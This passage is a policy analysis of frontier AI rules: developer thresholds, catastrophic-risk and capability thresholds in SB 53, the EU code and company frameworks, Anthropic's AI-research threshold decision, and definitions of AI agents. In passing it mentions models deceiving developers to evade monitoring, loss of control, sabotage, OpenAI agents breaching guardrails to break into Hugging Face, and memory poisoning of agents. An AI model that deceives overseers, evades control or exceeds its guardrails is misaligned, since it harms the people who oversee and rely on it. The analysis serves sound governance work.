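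Some bills use spending to help decide which companies count as frontier developers. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation. The July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines spending, revenue and compute. A "large frontier developer" would need a model above 10^26 operations and, over the previous 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. For a "very large" frontier developer, the revenue and spending thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion.

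This would be a more precise version of Curl's compromise. Even if the retailer counted as a frontier developer, its $12 billion in revenue wouldn't make it a large one unless it had also spent $1 billion on AI. The revenue condition still leaves a gap, because a laboratory that had spent $5 billion of investors' money but had no revenue would not be "large" either.

The main problem with any test based on company size is that a small company can have a powerful model. It could distil a leading model or fine-tune an open-weight one for a few million dollars and stay well below a spending threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in Senate Bill 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law. Supporters of company-based rules can reply that new dangers will usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, which gives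 governments time to prepare. That is plausible for abilities that still require enormous training runs, but governments may have little time if other companies can copy those abilities within months.

A spending test can also cover rich companies whose models are harmless. A carmaker that spends $2 billion a year on self-driving software could meet Michigan's test, as the Reason Foundation describes it, though its models can't help anyone make a weapon. Lawmakers can exclude the carmaker by also requiring a frontier model, as the FRONTIER Act does, but defining that model by compute would bring back the threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. Lawmakers could instead require only that the company develop general-purpose models. That would exclude the carmaker and still cover an efficient developer like Anthropic, but it still wouldn't cover the small company.

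## Which capabilities and harms count as dangerous

A developer covered by a law still has to decide which dangers to test for and how much danger is too much. Laws and company policies set three kinds of threshold. A harm threshold is based on the size of a disaster, such as 50 deaths. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through making a pathogen. A residual-risk threshold is based on the danger that remains after the developer adds safeguards.

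Suppose 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. The model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. On these invented numbers, the model adds an expected 0.08 successful attacks and 800 deaths a year. If safeguards stop 19 of the 20 people from getting any help, the expected number of added deaths falls to 40. The safeguards reduce the residual risk without changing the underlying model's capability or the harm a successful attack would cause.

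Of the three kinds of threshold, residual risk is closest to what people care about but hardest to measure, because it depends on how many attackers there are and how they adapt to the safeguards. Developers can test capabilities more easily. Most documents therefore combine all three, but weight them differently.

| Text | Size of harm | Ability of the model | Risk left after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
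| California Senate Bill 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Each large developer sets its own thresholds | The developer judges whether its safeguards are adequate |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | Each company defines tiers | Each company decides what is acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Anthropic | As bad as COVID-19 or worse, for novel weapons | Thresholds for weapons and AI research | A "strong argument" that catastrophe is not significantly more likely, as a recommendation to the industry |
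| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "High" and "Critical" levels | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, with no figure | Critical Capability Levels | The company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

### Catastrophic risk in California

Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's storage, use or deployment, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

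- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

To qualify under the law, an incident has to be both large enough and of a listed type. Some summaries wrongly treat the figures and the list as alternatives, as if any AI disaster with more than 50 victims would qualify. If a model helped a terrorist build a conventional bomb that killed 200 people, the incident would be large enough but not of a listed type. Ten separate attacks that each killed 40 people with a model's help would not qualify either, because no single incident has more than 50 victims.

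The condition about human oversight excludes much of the danger from hacking. If an AI agent shut down a hospital network on its own and 60 patients died, the incident would fit the definition. If a criminal directed the same model through the same attack step by step, the incident probably wouldn't fit, because the criminal supervised the model and the model didn't evade its user's control. The law has no such condition for weapons, so it covers a model that gives expert-level help even if a person makes every decision.

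The law also excludes three sources of risk: information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information is reasonable for a single fact from a textbook. It is harder to apply when a model gathers scattered public facts, puts them in the right order and corrects the user's mistakes, because that help is much more useful than the facts alone.

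A "critical safety incident", which a developer must report, is a separate term with four meanings:

1. access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights, without authorization, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

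Only deception by a model can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is harmed. The theft of a leading model's weights, for example, would not count until it led to an injury or a catastrophe. Even with deception, the developer must judge whether the behavior makes a catastrophe with more than 50 victims, or over $1 billion in damage, materially more likely. This gives a developer that would prefer not to report a lot of discretion.

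AI companies do not necessarily use California's terms in their own policies. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition of "catastrophic risk". It uses the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which are far above California's threshold of 50 deaths. Anthropic addresses the California definition in separate compliance documents. California requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under its law, so this duty probably applies to those documents and not directly to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

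### The EU's four systemic risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess for a model with systemic risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure
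- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers

The code covers some dangers that California's definition leaves out. It includes models that make hacking much easier for people, whether or not people supervise the model. It also covers harmful manipulation, which has no equivalent in Senate Bill 53. Under that bill, a model that swung an election would not create a catastrophic risk unless people died or property was destroyed. The code also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights.

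The code leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may also use other measures, such as how often a model behaves dangerously or an estimate of the probability of harm. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

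Two companies could therefore follow the code and reach opposite decisions about identical models. The regulator can challenge a poor justification, but the code contains no figure it can cite. California's law does contain exact figures for harm, but it doesn't specify what probability of such harm is too high.

### What the three leading companies count as dangerous

The three companies with the best-known capability thresholds have all revised them. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8 as current. OpenAI introduced the present wording of its two levels in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026. However, OpenAI applied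 the existing threshold for cyberattacks again in September. The Google DeepMind levels below are from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use them | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
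| New biological and chemical weapons | Replaces scarce experts for a well-funded team | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks many well-protected systems without human help | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
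| AI research | Could replace all the company's research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress | High: like giving every researcher a skilled mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or a fivefold speed-up | Acceleration: progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: could replace any research team at Google |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets successive thresholds. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical one could introduce unprecedented ways. Anthropic's thresholds don't form a single scale, and one of them depends partly on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that have access to sensitive assets, that people rely on heavily, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. The same model could meet this threshold inside an AI company, where it helps to train its successor, but not as a homework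 tutor.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The thresholds for biology differ in whom the model helps and what they are trying to make. Experts call the extra chance of success that a model gives someone "uplift". A novice-uplift threshold concerns people with little training who want to make a weapon that specialists already understand. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. Someone with that background might have a published description of a pathogen but not know why the cells in a flask keep dying, and a model that finds the mistake could enable them to succeed.

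Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a hypothetical team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs but lacks a rare kind of expertise. A model meets the threshold if it can replace one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds in the world, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. The model must also support the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it, and the weapon must be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

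Developers usually expect a model to cross the novice threshold first, because a general-purpose model that can replace a world-leading specialist can probably also teach a beginner. In principle, though, a model could cross either threshold without the other. A model might teach laboratory technique very well without being able to invent anything. A specialized design tool might help experts create a new toxin but be useless to someone who didn't know what to ask for.

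OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons are similar, and both concern people with a basic technical background. But OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, before today's chatbots existed. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for novel weapons, which assumes a world with no better AI than that of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from arguing that its model adds no danger because a rival's model already gives the same help.

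The upper levels differ more. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level without enabling a new weapon, if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated biological threat without human involvement. Under Anthropic's policy, that model would not cross the threshold for novel weapons if the pathogen was already known. It would more naturally fall under the threshold for known weapons, since automation would help people with basic training.

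Anthropic has also changed its upper threshold. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs, according to its version history. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons to better fit the danger it had in mind. A statement that a model "has not crossed the upper threshold" therefore means little unless it names the version of the policy.

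California, the EU and Google DeepMind also cover nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones, and OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological risks among the areas it is still researching.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks became important in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find flaws and write working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when a person gives it only a general goal.

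On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to everything the model did as an agent, including during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, after more tests, the company had decided by September 1 that Astra met the threshold. Astra was the first model the company had placed at this level.

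OpenAI thus took precautions before it was sure. This makes sense for a threshold based on ability, because it is hard to prove that a model can't do something, and a developer that waited for proof that it can might already have given people access. But OpenAI had to work out many of the precautions late. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. Another commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, questioned whether the High threshold was too high and how quickly a model might go from High to Critical. OpenAI went from High to Critical within a few months in 2026. On August 18, two weeks before it placed Astra at the Critical level, the company announced new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The monitoring added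 about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold, so an Anthropic model with the same hacking skills as Astra would not cross a threshold because of those skills alone. It might cross another threshold if it could also sabotage Anthropic's own work or greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic notes that it manages some risks outside the policy, so it may still address hacking. But outsiders can't use the policy to predict when hacking skills would lead Anthropic to add safeguards, whereas they can make at least a rough prediction from OpenAI's thresholds.

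Google DeepMind's cyber level depends on how much extra harm would result, so a model that made skilled criminals far more productive could reach it even if the model could not attack without human help. OpenAI would probably rate that model High. California would not count harm from the criminals' attacks as a catastrophic risk if the criminals supervised the model throughout.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

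AI that speeds up AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner and leave people less time to prepare for them. Anthropic gives this in its policy as a reason for watching AI research more closely than automation in other fields. The company considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that the automation of research probably helped to cause.

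Anthropic counts acceleration as dramatic if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate. Its two baselines are the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, both without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

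Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic's example is a year in which training compute grows threefold and better methods make each operation three times as effective. Together they give a ninefold increase:

3 × 3 = 9

Two such years in one would give

9 × 9 = 81

This would take more than making researchers twice as productive. If compute still grew only threefold, better methods would have to contribute a factor of 27 instead of 3 to reach 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods would have to improve three times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that researchers' work and the compute for their experiments are equally important for finding better methods. If the compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers would then have to work about nine times as fast to improve methods three times as fast.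 Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, she puts the increase at roughly four to nine times.

Anthropic has had trouble defining the threshold. An early 2026 version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The company clarified this in April and changed the threshold again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI makes research much faster but overall progress stays steady because new ideas are getting harder to find. AI could therefore do most of Anthropic's research without accelerating progress enough to meet the threshold.

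### The November 2026 decision

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

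On November 2, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its wider assessment three days later. According to a summary by Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and automation was probably the main reason they were still improving at that rate. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

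On November 9, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it filed an amended prospectus stating that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

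A company that uses expectations doesn't have to wait for benchmark results, which reflect research that developers finished months earlier. If it waited, it might find that it had crossed the threshold long before. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

But outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the redactions included forecasts for future models. The secrecy is less worrying here because Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold when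 it could have argued that it hadn't. It would matter more if a company used secret forecasts to decide that it had *not* met one.

The blogger thezvi expects companies to be less faithful to their thresholds than this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that a company whose model technically crosses a threshold in a harmless way will change the threshold or find some other way around it. Anthropic's revisions give this suspicion some support, since the company narrowed the threshold only four months before meeting it. But Anthropic still declared that it had met the narrower threshold.

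Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development, use AI to look for threats in them, test its models for bad behavior and do ambitious security research. It would delay development if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have an equally advanced model, or that every competitor that would soon have one had strong safety measures Anthropic had not yet matched. Otherwise, it doesn't promise to follow its recommendations for the industry if other companies don't, because less careful companies might then take the lead.

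### Would OpenAI or Google DeepMind have crossed a threshold?

If the same things had happened at OpenAI, they would probably have met its High threshold for AI research but not the Critical one. High requires an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Even the bottom of Cotra's range, a fourfold increase in researchers' speed, is more than one assistant would normally provide. She estimates the present figure may be about ten, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first and then need more and more help to keep up the pace. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about 12.

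A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by being a superhuman AI research scientist. Claude Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to meet this criterion, since Anthropic did not think it was close to being able to replace all its research staff. A model can also reach Critical by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, if that pace is sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. Doubling the pace would reduce that to ten weeks. Progress before October 2025 may already have been faster than in 2024, which would make the total speedup more than twofold, but it would have to have been 2.5 times as fast for the total to reach fivefold.

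Whether Google DeepMind's acceleration level has been reached depends on which facts are used. The level refers to a model that *has been* used to speed up AI development, making progress substantially faster than in the past. METR's finding would satisfy that wording, since a doubled pace is surely "substantial". Anthropic's stated reason would not, because the acceleration it expects has not happened yet. A company could still use forecasts to prepare for the level before its models reach it. Google DeepMind's separate automation level, for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost, would probably still not be met, for the same reason as OpenAI's superhuman scientist.

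Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling of the pace would therefore reach the highest level for AI research, while the same event would reach only the lower of two levels at OpenAI and, on the observed facts, at Google DeepMind. The three companies also attach different safeguards to their levels, so this difference alone does not make Anthropic's policy stricter overall.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

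Among the other companies' frameworks, Amazon's 2025 framework is closest to the common pattern. It sets one critical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one for cyberattacks and one for automated AI research. Microsoft's 2025 framework covers the same kinds of weapons, cyberattacks and "advanced autonomy", which includes AI research, and grades each from low to critical.

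In its 2025 framework, Meta first listed possible disasters involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, then considered what a model would contribute to them. It reserved its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of them. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's comparison with 2021. Under Meta's test, two companies with equally dangerous models could each argue that its own was not unique.

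xAI took a different approach in August 2025. It aimed for its deployed systems to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in its tests, such as questions about making weapons. This is a residual-risk threshold, because it measures what the system does with its safeguards on. It is easy to check, but the result depends on which questions the company asks. A system could pass if it refused 96 of 100 questions and answered the four most dangerous ones. The figure also gives little information about what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model after removing the safeguards.

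### Why the levels can't be matched one to one

OpenAI's High level is hard to match to a level at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, as four hypothetical cases show. The classifications of these cases are interpretations of the three companies' wording, not decisions by the companies.

| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot coaches a biology graduate through making a known pathogen that could kill thousands | Known-weapons threshold | High | Weapons level |
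| A model runs a robotic laboratory and makes a regulated pathogen without human help | Probably known-weapons threshold | Critical | Weapons level |
| A model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | No cyber threshold | Critical | Cyber level |
| AI doubles a company's pace of progress, and acceleration seems likely to continue | AI research threshold | High, probably not Critical | Acceleration level |

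OpenAI places a chatbot and a robotic laboratory at different levels, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind might treat them alike. Even if the companies' levels could be matched for biology, the same matching would fail for AI research, where Anthropic's single threshold covers both the full replacement of its staff and a much smaller change that OpenAI would probably consider High. Even when two companies agree that a model is dangerous, their requirements differ. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during the development of a Critical one. Anthropic has plans for each threshold but makes some of its strictest safeguards depend on what competitors do.

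The best reply is that these differences concern details and the companies agree on the main dangers. Most of them test whether their models can help with biological and chemical weapons, hack, do research or act on their own. They agreed on much of this before any government required it, and their frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, as GovAI notes. A new developer that tested its models in these areas would cover most of the harms that any of the frameworks is meant to prevent, whichever company's wording it copied.

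The reply is right about which tests to run. Two laboratories can use the same hacking test even if one calls a high score "Critical" and the other has no name for it. But this agreement is less useful for deciding what to do with the results. A customer comparing two suppliers might assume that a model OpenAI calls Critical is more dangerous than an Anthropic model that has crossed no cyber threshold, when Anthropic has no such threshold. To compare the models, the customer would need results from the same tests on both and to know whether the testers had turned the safeguards off.

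## What counts as an AI agent

An AI agent is, roughly, an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over several steps. Some of the dangers that companies test for, such as attacks on well-protected computers without human help, arise only when a model works as an agent. The EU AI Act doesn't define "AI agent", and the regulators and companies that have defined it disagree even over whether a chatbot that searches the web counts. They also use "agentic AI" to mean either any AI that acts as an agent or only several agents working together.

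### The old idea and the new one

Russell and Norvig's AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 adds goals, defining an AI agent as an "automated entity" that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals, according to *Agentic AI*, a text from the connected-device standards partnership oneM2M.

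A thermostat arguably meets this definition because it senses the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and has the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview for the French data protection authority, gives other examples that predate chatbots, including robotic vacuum cleaners and video game characters that follow decision trees. Researchers also studied groups of agents long ago. In a traffic simulation, for instance, each car is an agent with its own rules for speed, reaction time and safe distance, and no central program coordinates the cars.

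A definition this broad is useful in a textbook because one theory can then cover robots, software and even animals, but a law that used it would cover most devices with a sensor and a switch.

The newer idea is narrower and assumes a language model. Nannini and colleagues, for example, describe agents as AI systems that plan on their own, call external tools and carry out chains of actions with less human involvement. A language model by itself only produces text, so a developer who wants an agent has to add scaffolding that runs a loop:

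1. The software gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a request to use one of the tools.
3. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The model reads the result and chooses the next step, until it reports that it has finished or the software reaches a limit.

An agent trying to repair a program might run the program's tests, read the error message, edit a file and run the tests again. The agent chooses which file to edit. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

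Products can become agents gradually. In November 2022, ChatGPT only wrote replies. According to Darous's timeline, it gained web browsing in March 2023 and could connect to a much wider range of other companies' applications from June 2025. It also offered "custom agents" from November 2023, although at first these were little more than stored instructions. Depending on the definition, ChatGPT could have become an agent on any of these dates.

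### How regulators and companies define the term

In February 2026 the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper that compares existing definitions with the OECD's own definition of an AI system. All 18 sources it compared mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned data or input, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. The OECD describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, uses tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapts as circumstances change.

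The OECD generally uses "agentic AI" to mean several coordinated agents that split up a task and work on it for long periods with little supervision. Its summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes "agentic AI" and "AI agent" as "not interchangeable", even though "agentic" looks like the adjective for "agent". A coding agent that works alone all night is therefore an AI agent but not agentic AI.

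The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes the same distinction. Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, lists collaboration between several agents among the main traits that definitions of agentic AI share. But other regulators don't require this collaboration. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) uses "agent" for any software that carries out tasks with varying sophistication and autonomy. It uses "agentic AI" for systems that combine a language model or other foundation model with tools, which includes the overnight coding agent.

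Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) has an even simpler definition. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal". This doesn't mention actions, so read literally it includes a chatbot that only translates text. The AEPD probably means something narrower, since its guidance also lists action-taking, planning and memory among the common characteristics of agents, as Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports.

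According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it is broadly agreed that an agent must be able to take in and process input from its environment, and then carry out actions that may affect that environment. Such actions include function calls, in which a model gets other software to do something. The Commission doesn't mention goals or planning. It notes that people "sometimes" use "agentic AI" for combinations of agents and that the relation between the terms is still evolving. A 2025 Commission report on the European market was more definite and called agentic AI "a multi-agent system", according to *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of such definitions.

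The Commission believes the AI Act's existing categories are enough to cover agents. But Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*).

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, released in January 2026, defines agentic AI as systems that use AI agents to plan across several steps towards set objectives (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). The framework acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent and instead lists common features: agents usually plan and act over multiple steps, with some independence, to achieve a "user-defined goal". Its examples of actions are searching the web and creating files. Inria, as Darous quotes it,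 takes the opposite view of searching, because it considers agentic AI to depend on autonomy in action "rather than merely access to information".

In the United States, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, describes agents only as "capable of autonomous actions". NIST wants to support industry standards and open protocols, and to research how agents can prove their identity to each other and to people. In January, it asked the public how developers can secure "AI agent systems" and measure that security, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). NIST also sought comments by April 2 on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorization, and planned listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI, including in finance, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Voluntary work like this can start without an exact definition, but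 a rule requiring every agent to have its own digital identity would need one.

Among the companies, Anthropic makes the clearest distinction. Its December 2024 guide for developers separates agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. For example, an insurer's program that always extracts the details of a claim, checks them against the policy and drafts a letter is a workflow, even if a language model does all three steps. In an agent, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *Minding Mindful Machines*. OpenAI's guide to building agents similarly excludes simple chatbots and text classifiers, because their models don't control the sequence of steps. Google Cloud, quoted by Osmond and Jego, describes agentic AI as able to "set goals, plan, and execute tasks" and doesn't require more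 than one agent.

| Source | AI agent | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Senses, responds and acts to achieve goals | No definition |
| OECD | Perceives and acts with some autonomy; uses tools as needed; adapts | Several coordinated agents |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | A single system that performs tasks autonomously | Several coordinated agents |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Software that carries out tasks with varying autonomy | A language or foundation model combined with tools |
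| AEPD | An AI system that uses language models to meet a goal | One or more agents |
| European Commission | Processes input from its environment and acts on it | "Sometimes" several agents |
| Singapore | Usually plans and acts with some independence over several steps | Systems that plan across several steps, using agents |
| NIST | "Capable of autonomous actions" | No definition |
| Anthropic | The model directs its own steps and use of tools | No separate definition |

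ISO and IEC may eventually update their older definition. In the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) of their joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, one working group listed data management for agentic AI among its topics for the next 12 months, and another planned to identify possible projects on AI agents within 36 months. Neither plan commits the committee to a new definition. Work on a second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 began in October 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, a listing by the German standards body DIN. The listing doesn't give the amendment's subject. In August 2026 ISO (2026) also listed a proposed framework for "Managing Agent Trustworthiness", but it comes from the committee on blockchain and similar technologies and may not concern AI agents.

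### The "Mind the Gap" survey

Osmond and Jego, two postgraduate researchers, argue that definitions like these miss what makes a system an agent. In March 2026 they compared eleven texts with technical documents from six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. Only one of the eleven, the AI Act, is legislation. The others are mostly guidance and principles from public bodies, but they include a press release from the Bank of Singapore and an academic working paper about AI that obeys treaties. The researchers took the Singaporean government's position from a 2020 framework instead of the one from January 2026.

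They mainly criticize legal definitions for confusing a model's ability with the design of the system around it. They point out that a state-of-the-art model has no agency if it only writes text, while a smaller, older model is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can change a database. This distinction matters because the loop and the database access don't add to the model's training compute.

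But the survey offers little evidence that legal texts confuse agents with advanced models. Its example comes from the G7 group of large democracies, whose principles apply to "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". The G7 was choosing which AI needed the most scrutiny, not defining agents. It may have chosen badly, since its wording could miss an agent built on an older model. The AI Act, the OECD's recommendation and NIST's 2023 framework define AI systems in general. They don't distinguish agents from other systems, but they don't equate advanced models with agents either.

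The survey is more convincing on memory and learning. The government of New South Wales defines an agent as software that "adapts continuously through learning". Most agents run on a model with fixed weights, so they would fail a strict reading of this definition. They usually appear to learn because the software puts stored text back into the model's input. But Osmond and Jego go too far when they conclude that such a system "has not changed at all". The system changes when its stored text does, even though the model stays the same. If an attacker slips a false instruction into that text, the agent may behave very differently the next day.

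They also propose their own definition, which requires an agent to pursue defined goals by planning and carrying out several steps with tools, "with minimal human intervention", while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". The last condition excludes agents that breach their guardrails, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A regulator who used this definition could therefore lose jurisdiction over an agent when it went wrong.

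Osmond and Jego argue that by defining agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5 systems", regulators have in effect created a safe harbour for "Level 3" agents, in which one model plans and carries out several steps without persistence. Their survey never defines these levels, and none of the definitions it quotes uses them. They are right on the broader point that some definitions require several agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor's definition and the Commission's 2025 report do, as does the OECD's 2026 paper, which the survey doesn't cover.

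However, none of those three texts imposes duties on agentic AI, so they contain no duties from which a single agent could be exempt. Data protection law applies to whoever processes personal data, regardless of what they call their software. The AI Act doesn't use the term "agentic", so it doesn't favour a single agent over a group. Several other texts in the survey plainly include single agents. For example, New Zealand's guidance covers any system that performs tasks for a user by "designing its workflow and using available tools".

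The claim is therefore wrong about current law, but it is a good warning to anyone drafting a new law. If a legislature copied the OECD's description of agentic AI into a statute and attached duties to it, a developer could avoid those duties by giving all the tools to one agent instead of dividing them among several. That might make the system more dangerous, because a single mistake could then lead the agent to misuse every permission at once.

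### Which conditions are necessary

Definitions of agents keep returning to five conditions: a goal, planning, tools, persistence and limited supervision. Five examples help to test them:

- a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C
- a chatbot that searches the web before it answers a question about train times
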